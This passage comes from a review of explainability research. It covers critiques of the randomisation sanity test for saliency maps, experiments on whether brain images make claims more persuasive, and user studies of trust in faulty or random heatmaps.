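Binder and colleagues took up the question because the randomisation test's results conflicted with those of an occlusion test, which hides the regions that a map marks as most important and measures how far the class score falls. They replaced the 30 highest-scoring regions one by one with blurred copies, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three networks. Maps from guided backpropagation and several variants of layer-wise relevance propagation identified the important regions much better than maps from the gradient, gradient times input or integrated gradients.

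The occlusion results are evidence that the bright regions in guided backpropagation maps matter to a trained network, but they don't show that the maps highlight those regions because of what the network learned. Blurring removes edges, so a plain edge detector might also do well, and the comparison did not include one. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that occlusion is also flawed, since a partly blurred photograph is unlike anything the network saw in training. They reply that it at least tests the network people will use, whereas a half-random network is useless. That is a fair point about choosing a method for practical work, but testing whether the maps depend on learning requires a comparison with a network whose learning has been removed.

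### When the task decides the result

Yona and Greenfeld, in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of images can determine the test's result. A good map for a trained network should highlight the digit in an MNIST image. A random network may also respond mainly to the digit, because the image contains nothing else. The two maps could then be similar because both are correct. ImageNet photographs, which usually have one object near the centre, may have a similar effect.

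In the language of causal inference, the task is a confounder, because it determines both what the trained network learns and which images the researcher uses for the comparison. Yona and Greenfeld propose to average over tasks:

Λ(x) = Σₜ [S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)] · P(t | x)

S(x; M) is the map for image x and network M, Mₜ is a network trained on task t, and M′ is a random network. They then designed tasks in which a trained network has to attend to something that a random one would not single out:

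- They deleted the bottom half of half the MNIST digits and trained a network to spot the damaged ones. Even for intact digits, its guided backpropagation maps differed clearly from those of a random network.
- They added a rectangle or a circle to some digits, then trained one network to name the digit and another to identify the addition. Guided backpropagation highlighted the digit for one and the added shape for the other.
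- They paired photographs from two groups of ImageNet classes and trained a network to name only the object from the first group, which it did with about 77% accuracy. For an espresso beside a second object, the map marked only the espresso, while a random network's map marked both.

The experiments refute the claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the model. But their evidence is example maps judged by eye, and they compare against an entirely random network. They don't explain the more damaging result, that the maps hardly change when only the upper layers are random.

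The point about MNIST is also a better defence of the method than of the picture. If a trained network and a random one both give a map of the digit, both maps may be faithful, but a viewer who sees one of them still can't tell whether the network was trained.

### Images and text

In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) asked whether the findings about images also hold for language. They focused on integrated gradients, with and without the final step of multiplying by the difference between the input and the baseline.

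On an Inception image classifier, the maps made with the multiplication kept the structure of the photograph throughout the cascade. Without it, the maps looked random from the third step onwards, and their SSIM was almost half that of the maps made with it. Guided backpropagation failed the randomisation test even though it does not include this multiplication.

The text experiments used BERT, a language model fine-tuned to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Both versions of integrated gradients changed once the weights were random, and the typical similarity to the original explanations was close to zero. The difference comes from how the method scores words. BERT represents each word or part of a word as a long list of numbers, and integrated gradients scores every number. To get one score per word, researchers add up these scores, and the positive and negative ones largely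 cancel. The list also has no visible shape that could remain as an outline.

Kokhlikyan and colleagues conclude that maps are more sensitive to the weights for text than for images. But their main comparison uses SSIM for images and cosine similarity, which takes account of signs, for text. When they used rank correlation for both, the typical score fell to about zero for each. The contrast between images and text may therefore come as much from the measure as from the method. It does hold for what people see, because a photograph, unlike a sentence, leaves an outline in the map.

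### Two repairs

Hedström and colleagues tried to fix the test. Their first version deals with noise by averaging each network's maps over 50 slightly noisy copies of the image, then comparing the trained network's average with the randomised network's. As expected, the gradient and SmoothGrad looked worse, and guided backpropagation hardly changed. But the largest gap between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 in SSIM on VGG-16, and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so the noise that averaging removes explains only a small part of the gap.

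The second version does without similarity scores. It randomises the whole network and measures how much more complex the map becomes:

score = [ξ(ê) − ξ(e)] / ξ(e), with ξ = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

The maps before and after randomising are e and ê. To compute a map's complexity, ξ, the researcher sorts its pixel values into bins (100 in these experiments), and pᵢ is the share of pixels in bin i. A map with six pixels in one bin and two in another has a complexity of 0.81 bits. If the map after randomising has two pixels in each of four bins, its complexity is 2 bits and the score is (2 − 0.81)/0.81 ≈ 1.47. The random speckle method would score about zero, because its maps are equally complex before and after.

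This version changed the rankings considerably. Hedström and colleagues compared ten methods and a random map on four combinations of network and data. Guided backpropagation moved above the gradient and SmoothGrad. No method was best on all four, and all scored poorly in absolute terms. In some cases Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or a variant of layer-wise relevance propagation scored slightly below the random map.

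The new ranking is hard to interpret. The bins ignore where the pixels are, so a map whose bright pixels all moved from a dog to the sky would score zero. Guided backpropagation may also gain for the wrong reason. Nie and colleagues showed that it recovers more of the photograph from a random network than from a trained one, and a fuller copy could well have a wider spread of values.

Hedström and colleagues also measured the reliability of the original test and the new versions. A reliable test should give similar scores after slight disturbances to the images or weights and different scores after severe ones. On a reliability scale from 0 to 1, one of the new versions beat the original in all 16 comparisons, but the best result was 0.74 and some differences were tiny, such as 0.651 to 0.650.

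### A necessary condition

Defenders can answer the objection about noise by pointing out that nobody offered the test as proof of a good explanation. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* describes it as a necessary condition that even the most naive method should satisfy. Adebayo and colleagues likewise drew their conclusion about the methods that fail the test, which they called "inadequate" for tasks such as debugging a model. On this reading, the speckle method can pass the test without discrediting it.

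Methods can also be made to pass the randomisation test without changing their underlying principle. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modifies gradient times input and layer-wise relevance propagation to use the gradients for all the classes instead of only the chosen one. Both then pass, but the paper suggests only that the maps have "possibly" improved.

*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (Cedro and Chlebus, 2026) supports the same distinction. It compared 11 image classifiers, some pretrained on other images. Pretraining made the maps depend more on the learned weights, but it didn't consistently make them point to the right place. For ResNet-50, the share of a gradient map's top pixels that fell inside the marked region rose from 33% to 37% on photographs of pets, and fell from 29% to 25% on chest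 X-rays of COVID patients and others. The marked regions show where people see the animal or the infection. The network may use other parts of the image, so a low share doesn't prove a map unfaithful. But sensitivity to the weights doesn't guarantee that a doctor could use the map.

Calling the test a necessary condition does not answer the opposite objection, that good methods can fail it. If an accurate map can rightly stay similar after randomisation, a large change is not necessary either. The map must still respond to the weights to some degree, but all ten methods in Hedström and colleagues' experiments met this condition. Yona and Greenfeld suspect that it is too weak to distinguish between existing methods. Binder and colleagues would keep the test for detecting whether randomising has any effect, but not for ranking the methods that pass.

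### Which verdicts stand

These objections narrow the case against guided backpropagation but don't refute it. Its maps do depend on the lower layers and on the task, and they often mark regions that matter to the network. But they remain poor evidence of why a network chose one class over another. The cascade supports that conclusion, and so does Nie and colleagues' finding that the maps hardly change with the class. The objections also don't affect their proof about random networks.

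The verdicts on other methods are less secure. Gradient and SmoothGrad maps respond to the weights, but they outperform other methods partly because the test favours noisy maps. Layer-wise relevance propagation does badly when the upper layers are randomised but does well in occlusion tests, and the results differ between its variants. Researchers disagree about what the original experiments found for integrated gradients and gradient times input. A table in Sarpong and Commey's *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists both methods as having passed in 2018, while Kokhlikyan and colleagues cite the same experiments as showing that integrated gradients failed. Sarpong and Commey argue that a test result applies to one implementation on one dataset, not to a method's formula.

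## Do brain images make a claim more credible?

The randomisation test compares one picture with another without involving viewers, so it doesn't measure how a picture affects people's beliefs. By 2018 psychologists had been studying that effect for about a decade, using pictures of the brain. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in the oxygen content of blood, an indirect sign of how active different parts of the brain are. Researchers often present the results as a picture of a brain with the active areas in colour. Like a saliency map, this picture marks the regions that supposedly matter, and viewers can easily read more into it than the measurement supports.

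*Look Again* (Hook and Farah, 2013) documents how writers had for years called brain images seductive, dazzling and alluring. Some complained that colourful scans helped psychologists win grants and publish in leading journals, and others worried about their effect on juries. Early experiments seemed to confirm these fears, but most later ones did not, and words about the brain influenced readers more reliably than pictures of it.

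### Three experiments with brain images

McCabe and Castel (2008), in *Seeing is believing*, reported the result that started the dispute. They gave 156 students three invented news articles about brain research, each about 300 words long and containing a flaw in its reasoning. One article, "Watching TV is Related to Math Ability", claimed that watching television improves people's mathematical skills because watching television and doing arithmetic both activate the temporal lobe, an area at the side of the brain. Every student read one article with a brain image, one with a bar graph and one with no picture. The pictures illustrated a result that the text already described.

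The students then rated their agreement with three statements on a four-point scale. The brain image increased agreement with "The scientific reasoning in the article made sense", but the bar graph did not. Both pictures made the article seem better written, with average ratings of 2.92 for the brain image, 2.90 for the bar graph and 2.77 for no picture. Neither picture affected what students thought of the title.

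The brain image may have impressed the students only because it is more elaborate than a bar graph. In the next experiment, 128 students therefore read one article with a brain image and another with a topographical map, a colourful diagram of activity across the scalp that is harder to recognise as a brain. They again rated the reasoning higher beside the brain image, but the evidence for this difference is weak (t = 1.85). Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large, in either direction, about 7% of the time, which is above the usual 5% threshold.

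In their last experiment, McCabe and Castel used a real BBC article, "Brain Scans Can Detect Criminals", which contained no errors of reasoning. They asked 108 students whether they agreed that brain imaging can be used as a lie detector. Students who saw the article with a brain image agreed about a quarter of a point more on the four-point scale. Half of the students read a version in which a researcher criticised the conclusion. The criticism lowered ratings of the headline from 2.41 to 2.07 but had no significant effect on agreement with the conclusion.

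McCabe and Castel reported the three effects as 0.26, 0.20 and 0.40 standard deviations, which are small to medium by the usual conventions. Others exaggerated the results. For example, *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image* (Michael, Newman and colleagues, 2013) quotes an education journal's claim that brain images make "both educators and scientists" more likely to believe a statement, but McCabe and Castel had tested only undergraduates.

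### Whether the image added information

The experiments were meant to isolate the persuasive power of the image itself. McCabe and Castel called their pictures "informationally equivalent", meaning that a reader could infer the same information from each, but this isn't quite true. The bar graph had one bar for television and one for arithmetic, each showing the activity of the temporal lobe as a whole. Two tasks could produce equal bars while using different parts of the lobe. The brain images showed coloured patches of similar shape in similar places, which is better evidence that the two tasks have something in common. Students who gave a higher rating for that reason were responding reasonably to the extra information in the image.

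The topographical map had a similar disadvantage. It estimates the activity between a small number of scalp electrodes, so it locates activity less precisely than fMRI does.

This objection is only partly right. Even a perfect overlap between the two tasks would not show that television improves arithmetic, so the image supported one step of the argument but not the faulty one. Still, the students were rating the reasoning as a whole, and better support for one step could reasonably raise that rating a little. We therefore can't tell from the original experiments how much of the increase was excess belief.

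### Irrelevant neuroscience in words

People often cite another set of experiments as evidence for the power of brain images, although it included no images. In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008), Weisberg, Keil and colleagues described 18 psychological findings and gave either a good or a circular explanation for each. One finding was the "curse of knowledge", in which people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble switching to someone else's point of view and project their own knowledge onto others. The circular explanation was that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know, which only restates the finding.

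Some of the explanations also mentioned brain scans, which supposedly traced the curse to frontal lobe circuitry involved in self-knowledge. This detail gives a location in the brain but doesn't explain why people overestimate. According to the summary in *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024), adding it raised the ratings of circular explanations among 81 novices and 22 students of cognitive neuroscience. It did not raise them among 48 experts, who found good explanations less satisfying with the irrelevant neuroscience added.

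Weisberg, Keil and colleagues added neuroscience to explanations that otherwise had none, whereas McCabe and Castel added a picture to articles that were already about the brain. A reader may be swayed by one addition but not the other.

The text experiments also had two problems, described in *Superfluous Neuroscience Information Makes Explanations of Psychological Phenomena More Appealing* (Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues, 2015). The extra words made the explanations longer, and people may prefer longer explanations. The words were also inserted in the middle of the explanations. "This curse happens because subjects make more mistakes" is easy to recognize as circular. When a clause about the frontal lobe follows "because" instead, the restatement moves to its own sentence and no longer looks like a failed explanation. That could be why only the circular explanations benefited from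 the extra words.

Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015), in *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, asked 322 people to judge explanations. The participants preferred longer explanations and, independently of length, those that included neuroscience.

### Attempts to repeat the image effect

Gruber and Dickerson (2012), in *Persuasive images in popular science*, asked undergraduates to rate the credibility and reasoning of an invented science article. The article came with a brain image, another kind of image or no image, and the type of image made no significant difference to the ratings.

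Hook and Farah ran three experiments with 988 people, each of whom saw only one type of picture. In the first, 180 people read three short descriptions of invented studies, illustrated with brain scans, photographs or bar charts, and rated them on scales from 0 to 100. On average, they rated the reasoning 78 with brain scans, 72 with photographs and 75 with bar charts, differences small enough to be due to chance. The brain scans did make the research seem more interesting, with an average rating of 78, compared with 70 for each of the other pictures.

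In the second experiment, 194 people read real news stories about obesity, bullying and the appeal of babies. On a five-point scale, they agreed with the conclusions slightly less when the stories came with brain scans (3.75) than with photographs (3.80). In the third, with 614 people, agreement was 3.72 for brain scans, 3.74 for photographs and 3.67 for bar charts. The ratings for interest were also nearly the same, so the earlier effect on interest did not recur.

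Hook and Farah also found that people who think of the mind as separate from the body were no more affected by brain scans than people who think the mind is physical. They were testing a popular theory that brain images are fascinating because many people believe in this separation and are amazed to see the brain involved in something as personal as love.

Everyone in these experiments saw some kind of picture. If a photograph of a baby makes a story about babies more believable, a brain scan could have the same effect, and comparing the two wouldn't reveal it. Half of the participants in the experiments by Michael and colleagues saw no picture, so this problem doesn't arise there.

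Michael and colleagues had planned to build on the original finding but had trouble reproducing it. They then ran ten experiments with 1,971 people, including university students, high school students, members of the public and online workers. Everyone read the BBC article about lie detection, with or without the brain image, and answered McCabe and Castel's question. Michael and colleagues chose to repeat this experiment because it had produced the largest of the original effects. When they reanalysed its data, they found that the image had made more difference to students who read the criticism (0.56 standard deviations) than to those who did not (0.31). This was odd, since criticism should make readers more cautious, so they included the criticism in five of the ten experiments.

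The differences between the groups with and without the image ranged from −0.06 to 0.32 points. Only one was statistically significant, and it came from a sample of 68 people. In the largest experiment, with 529 psychology students, the difference was 0.04. Michael and colleagues combined their results with the original data and estimated the effect of the image at 0.07 points on the four-point scale, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.00 to 0.14. An effect of 0.07 is equivalent to 7 out of every 100 readers moving up one step on the scale while the rest stay where they are, compared with 26 out of every 100 for the original difference of 0.26.

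The size of the original experiment helps explain the gap. Each of its two groups had about 54 people, and answers in experiments of this kind typically have a standard deviation of around 0.65 points. Two groups of that size must differ by about 0.25 points for the result to be significant. If the true effect is 0.07 points, such an experiment can detect it only by overestimating it more than threefold.

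Michael and colleagues did not find that the image worked better on readers of a particular age or level of education. But they repeated only the last of McCabe and Castel's three experiments, in which each student saw a single article. In the other two, students could compare articles with different pictures. Schweitzer, Baker and Risko (2013), in *Fooled By the Brain*, directly repeated some of the original experiments and also ran variations on them. Their first four experiments gave no evidence of an effect either.

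### Words against pictures

These failures could have occurred because the public had become more sceptical about brain research since the original experiments. To check this, Michael and colleagues repeated the text experiment of Weisberg, Keil and colleagues five times with circular explanations. Combined with the original result, these experiments showed that irrelevant neuroscience text raised satisfaction by 0.40 points on a seven-point scale (confidence interval 0.23 to 0.57), so neuroscience evidently still influenced readers. The increase was 6.7% of the whole scale, compared with 2.4% for the image.

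The comparison may understate the image's effect. Michael and colleagues note that the BBC article already contained a good deal of neuroscience, so the text may have persuaded readers before they looked at the picture. The comparison also involves two different measures, satisfaction with an explanation and agreement with a conclusion.

Fernandez-Duque and colleagues compared the effects of neuroscience text and brain images by asking the same readers the same question about both. They ran four experiments with 385 students, but only the first, with 91 students, included images. Each student read 18 descriptions of psychological findings, each followed by a good or a circular explanation. A third of the explanations stood alone, a third ended with a sentence of irrelevant neuroscience, and a third ended with that sentence and a matching brain image from a scientific journal. Because the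 neuroscience came after the explanation, it could not hide any circularity.

The sentence explained nothing, but it raised students' ratings of the explanation by 0.88 points on a seven-point scale, slightly more than the 0.70-point difference between good explanations and circular ones. Unlike in the 2008 experiments, it helped good explanations as well as circular ones. Adding the brain image raised ratings by a further 0.05 points, which is well within the range of chance (p = 0.64).

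The remaining experiments tested why the sentence impressed people. An irrelevant sentence of social science, about as long as the neuroscience, raised ratings by a non-significant 0.18 points, while the neuroscience raised them by 0.48. Ratings were also 0.33 points higher with neuroscience than with irrelevant facts from genetics, physics and other natural sciences. The prestige of science in general therefore can't account for the whole effect. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues suggest that people regard the brain as the best explanation of anything the mind does, so any mention of it sounds like an explanation. Students who did well on tests of analytical thinking were about as susceptible as the others.

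Experiments with mock juries give a similar result. Hook and Farah cite two studies in which neuroscience testimony was more convincing than other testimony, but brain images did not add to its effect. A picture that draws people's attention does not necessarily persuade them either. In *Visual Attention and the Neuroimage Bias*, Baker, Schweitzer and colleagues (2013) showed people a court case in which a neurological defect might have explained what the defendant did. The case came with either a scan of the defendant's brain or a bar graph of brain activity. People attended to the two pictures differently, but their judgments did not suggest a bias towards the scan.

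Michael and colleagues guess that the image has so little effect because many readers lack the knowledge to interpret it. A diagram of a bicycle pump helps people understand the pump because they can connect it to things they know. Someone who doesn't know where the frontal lobes are, or how fMRI works, may get no more from a brain scan than from an ink blot. If this is right, the results may not carry over to a saliency map on a photograph of a bird, because anyone can recognise the bird. A saliency map is also often the only explanation a viewer gets, whereas the brain images in these experiments accompanied a written account.

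### When an image does make a difference

Schweitzer and colleagues did find an effect in their fifth experiment, in which people could compare brain images with other graphics. People who saw the brain image second rated it about half a standard deviation higher than the version they had seen before, while those who saw it first rated the two versions the same. This helps explain the original results, since the students in McCabe and Castel's first two experiments also saw more than one kind of picture. People who have just seen a bar graph may take a brain image for better evidence, or may guess that the experimenter is interested in the pictures.

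Newspaper readers seldom see the same story both with and without a brain image. Jurors are more likely to compare evidence that way, because one side may present a brain scan while the other has only a witness. But the chance to compare doesn't guarantee that images will have an effect. In a study by Fernandez-Duque and colleagues, students saw explanations with and without images, and the images still made almost no difference.

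The clearest evidence on the other side comes from Im and colleagues (2017), in *Extending the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations effect to popular articles*. In their study, 320 online workers in the United States rated the credibility of eight short articles that applied psychological findings to education. According to a summary by the University of Minnesota, each article made a sound argument, and the added neuroscience was irrelevant to it. One group read the articles without neuroscience. The others read them with a neuroscience finding in words, either alone, with a graph, or with a brain image.

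The words made the articles more credible only when they came with a brain image, not when they appeared alone or with a graph. This is almost the reverse of the result with the Villanova University students, for whom the words accounted for nearly all of the effect. Each participant saw only one type of presentation, so the effect did not depend on comparing pictures. It also remained after Im and colleagues controlled for participants' knowledge of neuroscience and education and their opinions of psychology.

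Jarrett (2018), in *The public find articles about education more convincing*, cautions that people may have rated the articles with more neuroscience higher because those articles were also longer and had richer pictures. Jarrett adds that information from genetics might have worked just as well as neuroscience, and that readers could reasonably have taken the neuroscience as further support, since it came from real studies of the same topics.

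Length is the weakest of these objections, because the articles with a graph also contained the additional text and gained nothing from it. The richness of the picture is a stronger objection, because a colourful brain scan differs from a plain graph in more than its subject. McCabe and Castel had included the topographical map to deal with this problem. Also, finding a significant effect for the brain image but not for the graph doesn't show that the two effects differ. No group saw the image without the text, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the image from the effect of the image and text together.

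*Making Sense of Research on the Neuroimage Bias* (Baker, Ware and colleagues, 2017) describes the research as a series of waves: early studies confirmed fears that brain images bias people's judgment, a second wave repeatedly failed to find the bias, and the newest studies found it again under certain circumstances. That description still fits, but the circumstances in which the bias appears are not well established. Comparison made the image more persuasive in one experiment but not in another, and the added text had opposite effects in two experiments.

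### Being satisfied and being convinced

Väth and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 60 experiments from 28 publications, covering both text and images. On average, neuroscience raised laypeople's ratings by 0.25 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.31). Without eight outliers, the average was 0.20. The results varied so much that a new experiment could plausibly find anything between −0.22 and 0.72, so it is unlikely that all the experiments measured the same thing.

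Text had a larger effect than images. Images alone had a weak effect, probably too small to matter in practice. Experiments that combined text and images did not reliably produce a larger effect than images alone. Their results varied widely, and those of Im and colleagues were among the most favourable.

The effect also depended on what participants were asked. Neuroscience raised ratings by 0.28 standard deviations when participants rated how satisfying or how good an explanation was, or how well they understood it, but by only 0.09 when they said whether they believed or agreed with a claim. If we pick at random one person who saw the neuroscience and one who did not, an effect of 0.28 means that the first would give the higher rating about 58% of the time, ignoring ties. An effect of 0.09 means about 53%, and no effect would mean 50%.

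The analysts noticed this difference only after seeing the data, so it is less secure than it looks. It is also confounded with the difference between text and images. Of the 18 results on belief and agreement, 11 come from the lie-detection article used by McCabe and Castel and by Michael and colleagues, and all 11 tested an image. The low average could therefore reflect the weak effect of images as much as people's reluctance to change their minds.

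Better evidence comes from experiments that asked the same readers several questions. Rhodes, Rodriguez and Shah (2014) added irrelevant neuroscience text to a description of a flawed study. The text did not make the study more convincing, and it only modestly improved ratings of the study's quality. But it raised readers' sense of having understood the study by 0.94 standard deviations, although they were no better at spotting the flaw. The type of material was the same for every question, so the difference between these effects must come from what the questions measured.

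Images can produce the same false sense of understanding. Ikeda and colleagues (2013) found that people thought they understood a scientific text better when it came with a brain picture rather than a bar graph, but they did not understand it any better. This may be the most important result for anyone who uses pictures to explain neural networks. An experiment that measured only whether people agreed with the text could have missed the effect.

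Publication bias may have inflated the averages in the meta-analysis, since it contains few small studies that found no effect. The effect fell by about 0.01 standard deviations a year, which is indistinguishable from no change.

Väth and colleagues tested the text effect more recently, without images. From 2008 to 2022, they had 887 biology and biochemistry students each rate one explanation of the curse of knowledge on a scale from −2 to 2. The good explanation scored 0.83 without irrelevant neuroscience and 0.28 with it. The circular explanation scored about zero either way. These students had some scientific training and all read about the same finding, so the result may not apply to other readers or other explanations. Results also varied a lot between classes, and the overall pattern became stable only after about 400 students.

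The online experiment that followed used all 18 findings and 430 people, from some without a high school diploma to professors of neuroscience. Irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings mainly among people with less expertise. Väth and colleagues estimated that it multiplied the odds of a higher rating by about 2.7 for people without a high school diploma, had no effect at around the level of a science degree, and lowered the odds by about 40% for researchers and lecturers in neuroscience. Replacing a circular explanation with a good one doubled the odds, a smaller effect than irrelevant neuroscience had on the least expert readers.

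## What people believe when a heatmap is wrong or random

The brain-image experiments tested whether a picture makes a claim more believable, but not whether readers would notice that a picture was wrong. Heatmap researchers can test this more easily by taking the map from the wrong network, shifting it to the wrong place or generating it at random, while leaving the AI's answers unchanged. If people's confidence depends on what a map shows, it should fall as the map gets worse. It usually does, but often by less than the damage would justify, and sometimes by too little to distinguish from chance.

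### Guessing ages from faces

Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, ran a randomised trial in which 1,058 online workers guessed people's ages from photographs of their faces. One group guessed without help, and another also saw the age that a neural network had predicted. Three further groups saw predictions from the same network together with a heatmap, a short guide to reading it and an instruction to consider it. Only the source of the heatmap differed between these three groups:

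- The faithful map came from the network that made the predictions. Chu and colleagues computed it with integrated gradients, and it mostly marked the area around the eyes and the lines on the face.
- The spurious map came from a second network. Its training photographs had backgrounds whose brightness depended on the person's age, so its maps often marked the background as well as the face.
- The random map used neither a network nor the photograph. A program chose a point near the border of the picture and scattered coloured blobs around it.

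| What participants saw | Average error (years) | Rating of the explanations (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph only | 10.0 | – |
| Prediction, no map | 8.4 | – |
| Prediction and faithful map | 8.0 | 5.37 |
| Prediction and spurious map | 8.5 | 5.05 |
| Prediction and random map | 8.7 | 4.71 |

Seeing the network's predictions improved people's guesses, but adding a map made no significant difference to the error. Another group saw no map, and the network was presented to them as a fallible teammate called Pat, with a picture of a robot. Their average error was 8.0 years, the same as for people who saw the faithful map.

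Ratings were only 0.66 points lower for the random map than for the faithful one, about a ninth of the scale's range. People who saw blobs on the wall behind someone's head still rated the explanations above the midpoint of 4. But the rating combined two questions: "How easy to understand were the AI's explanations? Did the explanations seem reasonable?" A person could find a random map easy to read without finding it reasonable.

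Some participants noticed the bad maps. One wrote that the network had done a poor job of recognising the face, but "the ages sound mostly correct so i sort of went with it". This was sensible, since the predictions were equally good whichever map came with them. Someone who ignored the predictions because of a random map would probably have guessed worse. So following the predictions is not enough to show excess trust, and the ratings are better evidence that people judged the maps too kindly.

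The map called faithful is also a weaker basis for comparison than readers might expect from the name. Chu and colleagues displayed the absolute values of integrated gradients, and maps displayed this way can look much the same for a randomised network.

### What "no significant loss of trust" allows

Chu and colleagues measured trust by how close a participant's guess was to the network's prediction. They report that faulty explanations did not significantly decrease trust, which is easy to misread as a finding that they had no effect. According to their regression, the guesses of people who saw only the prediction differed from it by about 3.7 years. The maps changed this distance as follows, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

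- faithful map: 0.4 years closer (from 1.1 closer to 0.4 further away)
- spurious map: 0.5 years further away (from 0.4 closer to 1.2 further away)
- random map: 0.5 years further away (from 0.3 closer to 1.5 further away)

All three intervals include zero, so chance could explain each difference. But the interval for the random map also includes a 1.5-year loss of trust, about 40% of the baseline. In the best estimates, trust rises after a faithful map and falls after a faulty one, as it would if viewers were sensible.

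The trial was too small to settle whether random maps reduce trust. Chu and colleagues planned it to detect a difference of one year, and the width of the interval suggests that a trial like this would detect a true loss of half a year only about one time in five. To show that random maps leave trust intact, researchers would have to decide in advance how large a loss would matter, then collect enough data to rule out one that large.

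Random maps may also have made some people rely less on the network's prediction, but the evidence is weak. When the prediction was poor and the person's guess was good, guesses made with the random map were about a year further from the prediction (interval 0.1 to 2.4). This difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and sorting guesses by accuracy also selects people who had already departed from a bad prediction.

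### Maps that are partly wrong

Before their experiment with artificial curves, Baer and colleagues decided that a drop of 10 percentage points in forward-simulation accuracy would be meaningful. That is two more mistakes in 20 predictions. Participants practised on 20 curves, learning the AI's answer after each one, then predicted its answers for 20 more. The heatmap showed them where to look, but they had to work out that a peak there meant one class and a valley the other.

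Accuracy was 69.0% with fully correct maps, 62.5% when the maps covered 85% of the relevant stretch, 54.4% at 70% coverage and 52.5% at 55%. The drop from fully correct maps to 70% coverage was clear, at 14.6 points (interval 7.0 to 22.2). The drop to 85% was inconclusive, because the interval ran from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. Accuracy did not fall significantly between 70% and 55%, and the data ruled out a drop of 10 points or more. Baer and colleagues conclude that there is probably a threshold between 100% and 70% coverage, below which further errors in the map make little difference.

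The flat stretch may have a simpler cause. A group that scores 54.4% is already close to guessing, so its accuracy can't fall much further. Accuracy fell by 6.6 points from the first level to the second and by 8.1 from the second to the third, which is about what we would see if it declined steadily until people were guessing. The experiment shows that a map with 30% of its highlighting in the wrong place can be nearly useless, but it doesn't show that people tolerate smaller errors.

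Individual results also varied widely. With fully correct maps, nearly half of the participants predicted at least 80% of the AI's answers, while many of the others were near chance. With the two worst kinds of map, nobody got more than 75% right. The errors reduced the number of people who worked out how to predict the AI, rather than making everyone slightly worse. When asked what pattern the AI used, 23 participants across the four groups described only the highlighting, not the curve underneath.

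People's ratings of the explanations correlated with their prediction accuracy only when the maps were fully correct, and even then mainly among people who scored 80% or more. Among those who scored lower, a small subgroup, the correlations ranged from −0.15 to 0.10. When the maps were 85% correct, most of the correlations were already close to zero, although some people in that group still predicted well. People with faulty maps therefore could not tell from their own sense of understanding that something was wrong.

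Every participant saw a heatmap, so the experiment can't show whether the worst maps had no effect or made people do worse than they would have without one.

### A map made without the network

Answering that question requires one group with no map and another with an uninformative map. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, included both in a forward-simulation experiment with 1,150 online workers. Participants studied some images with the classifier's answers, and in some groups with heatmaps too, then predicted its answers for new images. The control group saw maps from a program that marks the parts of a picture likely to draw the eye. The program doesn't use the classifier, so it plays the same role as the edge detector in the argument for the randomisation test.

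There were three tasks. In the first, the classifier told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. The second involved leaves that non-experts find hard to sort. The third used ImageNet photographs, half of which the classifier had got wrong. The table gives the average accuracy of participants' predictions over three rounds:

| Maps seen while studying | Husky or wolf | Leaves | ImageNet |
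|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Control map, made without the classifier | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Gradient | 65.6% | 84.8% | 60.0% |
| Gradient times input | 65.7% | 79.6% | 56.7% |
| Integrated gradients | 71.1% | 83.4% | 58.7% |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0% | 85.0% | 55.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |

People can evidently learn something true about a network from a heatmap. Grad-CAM raised accuracy by about 21 points on the husky task, presumably because its broad patches of colour made the classifier's use of the snow obvious. The control map didn't help, so the gain came from what the Grad-CAM maps showed, not from simply having a picture to look at. On the ImageNet photographs, however, no method helped, and the people who had studied Grad-CAM maps did worst.

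*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes this experiment again and suggests that a wrong explanation is worse than none. The figures only partly support that. People with the control map did 3 to 4 points worse than people without maps on two tasks and 1.5 points better on the third. Each group had about 30 people, so differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

Colin and colleagues also found that standard mathematical measures of faithfulness did not predict which methods would help people. A method's usefulness depended heavily on the task. A coarse map can show that a network relies on snow, but it may not help when the right and wrong answers depend on details of the same object.

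### How a map's appearance affects trust

Colin and colleagues did not test guided backpropagation, the method whose maps hardly change when the upper layers of a network are random. Kares and colleagues did, and found that its crisp outlines neither appealed to users most nor helped them most. They had expected both, on the theory that people perceive edges better than surfaces. Satisfaction with the explanations varied as little as trust did, with scores between 3.9 and 4.0 out of 5 for guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM and LIME.

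Besides estimating the classifier's accuracy, the participants looked at six new images from each class and judged which ones the classifier would get right. They were wrong about 37% of the time after seeing Grad-CAM maps, 39% after guided backpropagation and 40% after LIME. Only the difference between Grad-CAM and LIME was significant. Participants who saw guided backpropagation maps therefore did about as well as the others, but they could also see the photographs, and people can often guess without a map which photographs are hard to classify.

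The lack of a difference in trust needs the same caution as the result for random maps of faces. The estimated difference in trust between guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM maps was almost zero, but its interval extended about a third of a point in each direction. Every group also saw a map, so the experiment can't show whether any of the three methods raised trust. It does suggest that users gave no less trust to a method with a known fault, but their maps gave no sign of that fault.

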